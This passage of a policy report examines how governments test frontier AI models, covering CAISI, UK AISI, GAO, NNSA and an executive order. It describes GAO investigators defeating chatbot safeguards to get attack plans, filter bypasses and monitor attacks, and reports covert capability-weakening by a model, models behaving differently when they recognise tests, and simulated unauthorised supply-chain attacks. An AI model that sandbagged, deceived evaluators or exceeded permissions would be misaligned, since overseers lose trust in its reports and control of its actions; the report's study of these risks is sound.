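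The calculation also assumes steady progress. CAISI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set new records, so the line falls below the frontier after a sudden jump. Such a jump occurred in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had observed. UK AISI warned that its lag figures could not predict whether open models would repeat those advances.

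In July, a government that tested only open-weight models would have missed the most alarming new ability, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. It is the highest level in ExploitBench. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20.

Open-weight models closed much of this gap within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI's separate assessment on September 17 ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model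 at hacking. The lag had held at about five months, and for most of that time tests of open models gave little sign of what was coming.

GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit-building tests. In its published description, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, so a foreign agency looking for signs of a new base model would have found none. Even Z.ai, with all its internal data, wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected."

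The lag could also change if open-weight developers lost a source of training data. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, open-weight models resemble the frontier partly because they copy it after a delay. If American companies blocked this extraction, known as distillation, the lag would probably grow, and tests of Chinese models would then reveal less about what American companies could do.

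Some decisions should depend on what a model can do, not on how far it lags behind the frontier. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that governments should judge the capabilities of Chinese systems in absolute terms, because a dangerous system is dangerous even if an American one is better. Kimi K3, for example, was far behind the leading models but could still take over a small simulated network. A government that has a model's weights can test directly whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability, without needing a closed model for comparison.

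### The part that needs the developers' help

The testers ran the closed models in these comparisons without some of the safeguards in the products that customers buy. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors around a model) disabled. The refusals trained into the models stayed active. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also used American models without such filters. Customers can't switch these filters off, so the testers needed the companies' cooperation.

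A state without that cooperation would risk underestimating how far open models lag behind closed ones. If a filter blocks GPT-5.5 halfway through a hacking task, the test records a failure, and the closed model looks closer to the open one than it is. The state would then underestimate the frontier, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the state is trying to detect an emergency.

A state could test an open-weight model itself and compare the result with the scores CAISI has published for closed models. Japan or any other country can do this with a public benchmark such as ExploitBench. Small differences would mean little, because CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 moved from 21% to 24% between two assessments in the same month. The state would also be relying on another government's work, and on the companies that let CAISI remove the filters from their models.

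Open weights also make private tests easier to protect, because a tester can run a downloaded model without sending the questions to anyone else. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, so its questions had to leave its own machines. A promise not to keep those questions or train on them is another form of cooperation.

### How quickly the results arrive

The Commerce Department's CAISI began publishing assessments of Chinese models in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST. It took 36 days to publish its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model released that November. By June 12, 2026, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. CNAS complained that all three had appeared weeks or months after the models' release, and wanted a public assessment within 72 hours.

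The GLM-5.2 results, in July 2026, came a little faster. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later, so officials could presumably read the findings before the public did. The Kimi K3 results took only a week but relied on narrower evidence. CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and the estimate had an unusually wide margin of error.

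A month's delay in testing is tolerable for following a trend. It is more serious when an open-weight model is dangerous, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Moonshot and Z.ai both left an interval between announcing a model and publishing its weights. A government that got access during that interval could warn hospitals or software companies in time, but it would have to ask the developer for access or buy it.

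The supply of models to test also depends on developers, now mostly Chinese ones. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules as the models became more capable. If China restricted publication, other governments would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they would learn less about the frontier from those models each month.

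## What can a government learn by testing closed models as a customer?

A government that pays for access to a closed model can learn some of what the model can do, but it can rarely show that the model can't do something. When the model fails a test, the cause may be a lack of ability, a safety filter or a badly designed test. Still, nearly any state can buy an account, and the most capable models on sale are closed.

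### What a paid account allows

An agency with an account can ask questions, upload files, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and repeat a test as often as its budget allows. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a task in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes one million costs $150.

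Unlike a tester with downloaded weights, the agency can't retrain the model to remove its refusals or switch off the company's filters. It also has to send its questions to outside servers. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, though it promises not to train new models on this data.

A customer also cannot confirm which model answered. The service may give a model's name, but only the company knows which model is running. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, Fable 5 would deliberately give a weakened answer, without telling the user, when it detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised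 the day after launch and said it would make the limit visible.

The ability to speed up AI research matters most in the loss-of-control scenario. A government that tested Fable 5 for this ability on launch day could have measured the weakened version, and would have had reason to suspect this only if an official had read the system card.

### How GAO tested four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested four AI services without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, and the results became public on November 18 in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

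GAO chose the four services with the most users: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned each a scenario, either a bomb attack meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The report labels the services A to D, so readers can't tell which service gave which result. Investigators ran the experiment once on each service, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

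*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes the procedure. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four services. They then improvised, basing each question on the previous answer. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Each test would end when the service produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

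All four services produced a plan that GAO judged viable, each in under 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They checked the plans by visiting sites and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. The plans contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

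Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that the tests covered earlier models. SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and counted three that fell short of its current policy. OpenAI's count doesn't contradict GAO's finding, because someone can assemble a dangerous plan from answers that are mostly acceptable individually.

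GAO was mainly measuring the strength of safeguards, but its tests also produced a rough finding about capability. GAO reported that the models put together attack plans within hours when a person would have needed weeks or months, although the information in the plans wasn't new. To measure how much the models added, GAO would have needed a comparison group planning the same attacks without them, and none of its four tests had one.

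One attempt per service also leaves the success rate uncertain. If each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, the investigators would still have succeeded on all four services about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The results show that patient people could defeat these safeguards in spring 2026, but not how often they would succeed.

### Filters that hide ability

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has its hacking safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations can use it. Fable 5, which is on general sale, has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. At launch, if the classifiers flagged a request as related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user was notified. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in the rest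 Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

A customer can therefore measure most of Fable 5's ability at ordinary work such as programming, but not its ability to hack. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model.

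When two models share the work, the customer's score is a weighted average:

Measured score = (1 − r) × Fable 5's score + r × Opus 4.8's score

Here r is the share of tasks that the filters send to Opus 4.8. As a hypothetical example, suppose Fable 5 could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve 40%, and the filters rerouted 90% of them. The customer would measure 44%. A tester who counted the notices and tested Opus 4.8 separately could calculate the 80%, provided the rerouted tasks were no harder than the others. If the filters caught every task, the score would contain no information about Fable 5.

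Customers who use the programming interface can avoid this mixture. Anthropic advises them to set up the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves, so a tester can leave it off and record a blocked request as blocked. The result is more accurate, but the tester still doesn't learn what Fable 5 would have done.

The filters can also respond to things that have little to do with the question. Anthropic says the classifiers for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, check everything the model reads, including files and search results. The company also considers "account trust signals" when refining its safeguards, so a tester's new account might be treated differently from an established customer's. The filters also change. Anthropic updated a biology classifier on August 6, so the same weights could score differently in July and September.

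#### What a bypass proves

An agency could try to get past the filters, as GAO did. That may be harder with newer models. Anthropic reported at launch that outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. It acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

Even a successful bypass of a model's safeguards may not reveal a capability unique to that model. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company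 tried could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but other customers could check much of it by giving the same prompts to older models. Officials who learn of a bypass should make this comparison before treating the bypass as evidence of a new danger. In this case, the government lifted the controls on June 30.

A test can be hard to repeat once the company knows about it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. A government that wanted to study the behavior further would have had to find a different technique.

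### A better setup can add 30 points

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it a task, carries out its actions and manages its notes. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a model interactive puzzles without stating the rules or the goal. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

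The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored less than eight points higher than its predecessor, while changing the harness had added 37 points to the predecessor's score.

An agency looking for danger should focus on the higher score, because a company or a capable attacker would use whatever setup worked best. People can reasonably disagree about which score better describes the model, since the harness may account for part of the result. A customer can build its own harness and try many versions, but an agency's first result is likely to be too low because the developer has usually had longer to learn what suits its model.

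### When a model recognises a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. This also affects tests run by paying customers. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability or refuse something it would do for an ordinary user. In either case, the agency would underestimate the danger.

Covert customers can make a test harder for a model to recognise, because a long conversation with an apparently ordinary subscriber, like those in GAO's tests, looks less like an examination than 500 benchmark questions in a row. An agency can also give a model the same task twice, once in the format of a benchmark and once as ordinary work. A large difference in scores would be a warning sign that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that it behaves the same, because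 the model might have recognised both tests or neither.

The most direct check is to see whether the model's reasoning mentions a test, but customers have limited access to that reasoning. Anthropic lists attempts to extract Fable 5's "summarized thinking" among the requests it blocks.

### Do the terms of service bind a state?

Companies' terms can forbid some of the most useful tests. GAO obtained its results by getting around safeguards, which usage policies commonly prohibit without permission. Anthropic's consumer terms also ban using its services to develop competing products or to train AI models, which could affect a national laboratory that wanted to build its own model.

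A government's own law largely determines whether such terms bind it, and a legislature can authorise officials to break them. In the United States, the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts authorised investigations by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. GAO and CAISI don't clearly belong to either group, and a university that tests models for the government would be even less sure of protection. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a service's terms is less likely, by itself, to count as hacking. It is less clear whether this applies to getting around a filter, because a filter is a technical barrier as well as a rule.

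Losing the account is the more immediate risk. After GAO's tests ended, one company suspended the covert account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error, Brinsa reports. A law that protects testers from lawsuits does not require a company to keep serving them unless it also compels access, as the EU AI Act does.

Foreign governments' access also depends on the developer's home state. The June export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, but Fable 5 did not return until July 1. A foreign agency that began testing Fable 5 at launch would have had three days of access before losing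 it for almost three weeks.

### A lower bound, and only for released models

Nearly all these errors make a model look weaker than it is. A customer's test therefore gives a lower bound on ability. If the model completes a task it could not have memorised, the company's product can do at least that much. One such result might justify emergency action if the task is dangerous enough and older models can't do it. A failure is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do. An agency can strengthen that evidence by trying several harnesses and many attempts, but it can't rule out an ability that a filter is hiding. To do that, it needs a version with the safeguards removed, which a company provides only by agreement or under legal compulsion.

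A government can learn little from the bound about models that a company has not released. The public could first buy access to a model of Mythos Preview's class on June 9, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. During those weeks, a government that relied on paid accounts would have tested older and weaker models. When it could buy access to Fable 5, the filters still blocked the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

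## Are government testing bodies independent of the companies they test?

Government testing bodies are only partly independent of the companies they test. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain employ their own scientists and write some of their own tests, so no company decides what they ask or how they score the answers. But they can examine an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, only if the developer provides it, and neither has the legal power to demand one.

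### What the bodies own

Experienced staff are the hardest resource for a testing body to replace. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). Such people know how companies build and test models. They may also share the companies' assumptions or hope to return to industry, but a government that refused to hire them would struggle to find anyone with experience of frontier models.

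Both bodies also have tests of their own. UK AISI built the simulated networks it uses to test models' hacking ability, and CAISI built PortBench, the private programming test. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has started another program that grades models on exclusive data.

CAISI sometimes gets outside help with its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful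 use. Scale keeps the questions private, but the government still shares them with a contractor that also works for private companies.

UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It can run open-weight models on them, but it needs a large budget to pay for access to closed models. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate the risk from hacking and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). When its staff let models use more compute on each task, they measured greater ability, and frontier capabilities also appeared to advance at a different rate.

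### What they borrow

The companies give the testing bodies early access to models, versions with fewer safeguards, and technical help. This help can be as simple as the prompt wording that Z.ai supplied for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests.

UK AISI says its work with companies also gives it privileged access to how they develop models. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. This work bears on the fourth question, what a model is actually doing, because when a monitor misses bad behavior, the company doesn't know about it either. A tester can't lawfully attack these monitors without the company's permission.

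### CAISI and UK AISI compared

CAISI changed its name in autumn 2026, but most of its work that year came out under the old name. Its current mandate appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Main tasks | Serve as industry's main contact in government; run unclassified tests of national security risks; assess foreign systems | Test frontier models; study misuse, alignment and human control; inform British and allied governments |
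| Funding | About $15 million in 2026 | £66 million a year |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Voluntary collaborations, including with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Power to compel access | None | None |

A third of CAISI's $15 million in funding comes from a government technology loan. Transformer notes that Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, so an administration could shrink or redirect it without asking Congress. One bill would have raised its funding to $20 million, and an earlier discussion draft would have authorised $100 million.

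CAISI and UK AISI have different mandates, which matters for emergencies. NIST tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. UK AISI also studies whether models can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves and evade human control, the abilities involved in the loss-of-control scenario. The government body with the clearest remit to look for those abilities is therefore in London, while most of the companies it would need to examine are in California.

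CAISI also has a conflict of interest that does not depend on any company. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy first among the center's focus areas. Its mandate also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A finding that a leading American model was dangerous would make both jobs harder. Nothing public suggests that CAISI has softened a result for this reason, but most of its results on American models are not public.

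### Agreements with five companies

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that these continued under updated terms. The five companies did not include Meta, whose internal models METR has examined, or any Chinese developer.

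CAISI gets much better access to models than a customer does. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

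UK AISI had evaluated over 30 leading models in the two years to December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). This total can't show whether UK AISI does more testing than CAISI, because CAISI counts evaluations rather than models. Transformer reports that the companies' published descriptions of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's tests may have been weaker, or it may have reported its findings privately.

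The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from the web within about a week, without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The agreements apparently remained in place.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

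The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether each model meets that threshold. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

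They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company can also help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

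Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting to the designation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The article also notes that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. That is true for models on the market, because the NSA can download them or buy access without the developer's consent, but it can't assess an unreleased model until the company hands it over.

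Even a public model may be hard to assess properly without the developer's help if it has filters like Fable 5's. For a classified test, the NSA would also need the model on a secure system to keep the questions off outside servers, and the developer would have to agree to put it there. It might do so as a supplier to the government. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

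The 30-day period can also start after a company has begun using a model internally. If partners had received Mythos Preview on April 7, when Anthropic published its description of the model, the framework would have given the government access from March 8 at the earliest, 12 days after internal use began. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have covered the whole period of internal use. Trump rejected that draft, saying he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead. The framework's 30 days of access don't apply to a model that a company never plans to share with partners.

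The order's tests cover hacking only. An AI system that could help someone make a pathogen, or that sped up AI research tenfold, would not count as covered unless it was also good at hacking. The model in the loss-of-control scenario can find new software flaws, so the NSA might notice it but would learn nothing about the runaway research from the score. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find a risk, and that the order relies on existing budgets.

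### CAISI stops publishing, then partly resumes

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave the instruction amid worry that criminals could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing internally.

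Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI published again on July 17, with its assessment of GLM-5.2. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on July 23, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. It has also issued advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to NIST, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The model assessments were all of Chinese systems. They included American models for comparison, so readers still learned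 something about the frontier, but only about the models CAISI chose to include.

This is narrower than what the two governments used to publish. In late 2024 the British and American institutes released joint pre-deployment evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the halt, UK AISI has been more open about American models than its American counterpart has. On September 28, for example, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

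### A framework that only participants can read

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so three of the companies that the government wants to examine had a say in the rules. Consultation is normal, and a voluntary scheme that the companies disliked would have no participants, but outsiders can't tell what the companies asked for or got.

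Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open-weight models has little effect on what the government can learn after their release, because it can download them. But the framework includes no invitation for their developers to show them to anyone before release, when a warning would be most useful.

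Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government reached an agreement with the group later that month but then declined to produce the key documents. In a letter dated October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

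The government had to describe the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from June 25, so the process was already operating more than a month before the framework was complete. The government derived the partners from confidential customer lists, so it relied partly on information from the companies even when choosing who should see a model early.

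### The argument over secrecy

The NSA has reasons to keep its testing secret. If the benchmark were public, a developer could train a model on it, or adjust the model to score just below the threshold. Detailed results could show criminals which attacks the best models can carry out. A list of trusted partners would show foreign spies where to look for early access to a powerful hacking tool. Companies may also reveal more to an agency that keeps their customer lists private.

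These reasons apply to questions, detailed results and names, but less strongly to the rules on which companies may take part, which abilities count, and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That may be true of some passages, but nobody outside the process can check, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim by early November.

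Critics object mainly to the power that this gives the executive branch. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release models and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This overstates the government's formal power, because the order rules out licensing, but the administration did delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. A legal commentary on Mondaq also suggests that companies may find participation close to mandatory, because refusal would invite scrutiny and harm their reputations.

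In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. The coalition also argues that secrecy favors the largest developers, The Next Web reports, since smaller and open-source ones have to work without knowing the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allied governments also have to guess how the administration will apply its policy.

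Under this arrangement, a few agencies learn much of what only the companies knew before. This is an improvement for a government facing an emergency, because the officials who can act would have evidence from their own tests. But Congress, the courts and other countries would still have to trust someone else's tests, the NSA's instead of a company's. An agency could exaggerate a danger to justify controls, or play one down to protect the industry, and few people could correct it.

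The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June show why outside checks matter. Anthropic claimed that older models could do what had alarmed the government, and other customers could test much of that claim. Nobody outside could have tested it if officials had acted on a classified score for an unreleased model. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model only days before the controls, but according to Transformer its results had little influence on the decision.

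### If a company withdrew

If one of the five companies stopped cooperating, CAISI would still have its staff, PortBench and the records of its earlier evaluations. It could test the company's products as a customer, and open-weight models as before. It would lose access to the company's unreleased models and could no longer measure abilities that filters hide.

Test results go out of date quickly. If the frontier kept rising as fast as it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a six-month-old measurement would be about 350 points too low on CAISI's scale, so the newest model's odds of solving a given task would be roughly seven times those of the last model tested. CAISI could close part of the gap each time the company released a product.

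UK AISI would keep more of its ability to test because it has a larger staff and budget. It could make more attempts with better harnesses on the public product, and search for ways past the filters. But its access depends on the US government as well as the company. June's export controls required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, including British officials. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, so each might help the other if a company withdrew from only one of them. That help would be least dependable during a dispute between the two governments.

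The NSA would keep its benchmark and its power to designate a public model as covered, but it would have no unreleased model to test. It could still collect intelligence, which is a different kind of evidence.

Companies have reasons to stay in these testing arrangements. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the publication halt, and the export controls showed how much an angry government can harm a product. UK AISI's record is also somewhat reassuring. After its embarrassing August report on Mythos 5, it published a further investigation in October into the causes of the behaviour it had reported, so it evidently had enough material to continue.

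A company could also resist testing without openly refusing. It could deliver a model late, or provide an early snapshot weaker than the version its staff were using, and a tester would find it hard to prove either. Because cooperation is voluntary, officials also couldn't treat a refusal as a sign of danger, as the company might only be protecting a trade secret or a launch date. If cooperation were a legal duty, as the bills before Congress propose, officials could at least investigate an unexplained refusal as a violation.

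Most other countries have less access to companies' models, so they have less to lose if a company withdraws it. Australia and Germany have agreed to work with UK AISI on AI safety, and Britain can pass on some of what it learns. If an American company ended UK AISI's access, Australia and Germany could lose that information too.

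## Could national laboratories give the state its own view of the frontier?

National laboratories so far give the state only a partial view of the frontier. They have secret knowledge that companies lack, and similar research centers could check the work of the agencies that test models. But US laboratories rely on companies for hardware and for some of their most capable models. Their largest planned AI computer would have about a sixth the capacity of the largest private site. They could still learn a good deal about the frontier by training smaller models.

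### Testing what only cleared staff can judge

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a state knows something that a developer doesn't. A tester can't tell whether a model has given a dangerous answer about bomb design without knowing the right answer, which in the United States is classified. A company's staff could mistake nonsense for a working design, or miss the detail that makes an answer dangerous. Hacking is easier to check without classified knowledge, because a tester can run an exploit to see whether it works.

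The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reported the same difficulty in January 2026. Experts at its meetings suggested avoiding it by studying the security of nuclear sites and materials instead. This work is useful, but it leaves the question about bomb design to the government.

In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, leads this testing. In April 2024 it began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

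The testers' findings about Claude's nuclear knowledge are not public, but Anthropic has described a tool that came out of the work. After a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see, and the team used it to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations with Claude.

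NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it was right 96.2% of the time. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures show how many of the prompts were harmful:

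Share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-20 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real traffic, where almost nobody asks how to build a bomb, even a 1% error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them.

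This work depended on Anthropic throughout. The company supplied the model, built the classifier and runs it on its own traffic, so NNSA would normally hear of a real attempt at misuse only if Anthropic reported it.

In early 2026, the government itself put the arrangement at risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. By March 6, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The review didn't necessarily stop the nuclear tests, but it came within two weeks of Anthropic's staff starting to use Mythos Preview, when government testers had the most to learn. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports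 that many agencies were still using Claude in September.

NNSA has also lacked equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million upgrade that began in December 2025, partly because limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models". The money must also pay for wildfire monitoring and a tool for assessing radiation accidents. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, NNSA asks Congress for funds to keep experts who can evaluate frontier models quickly, and plans to study both open-weight and proprietary models.

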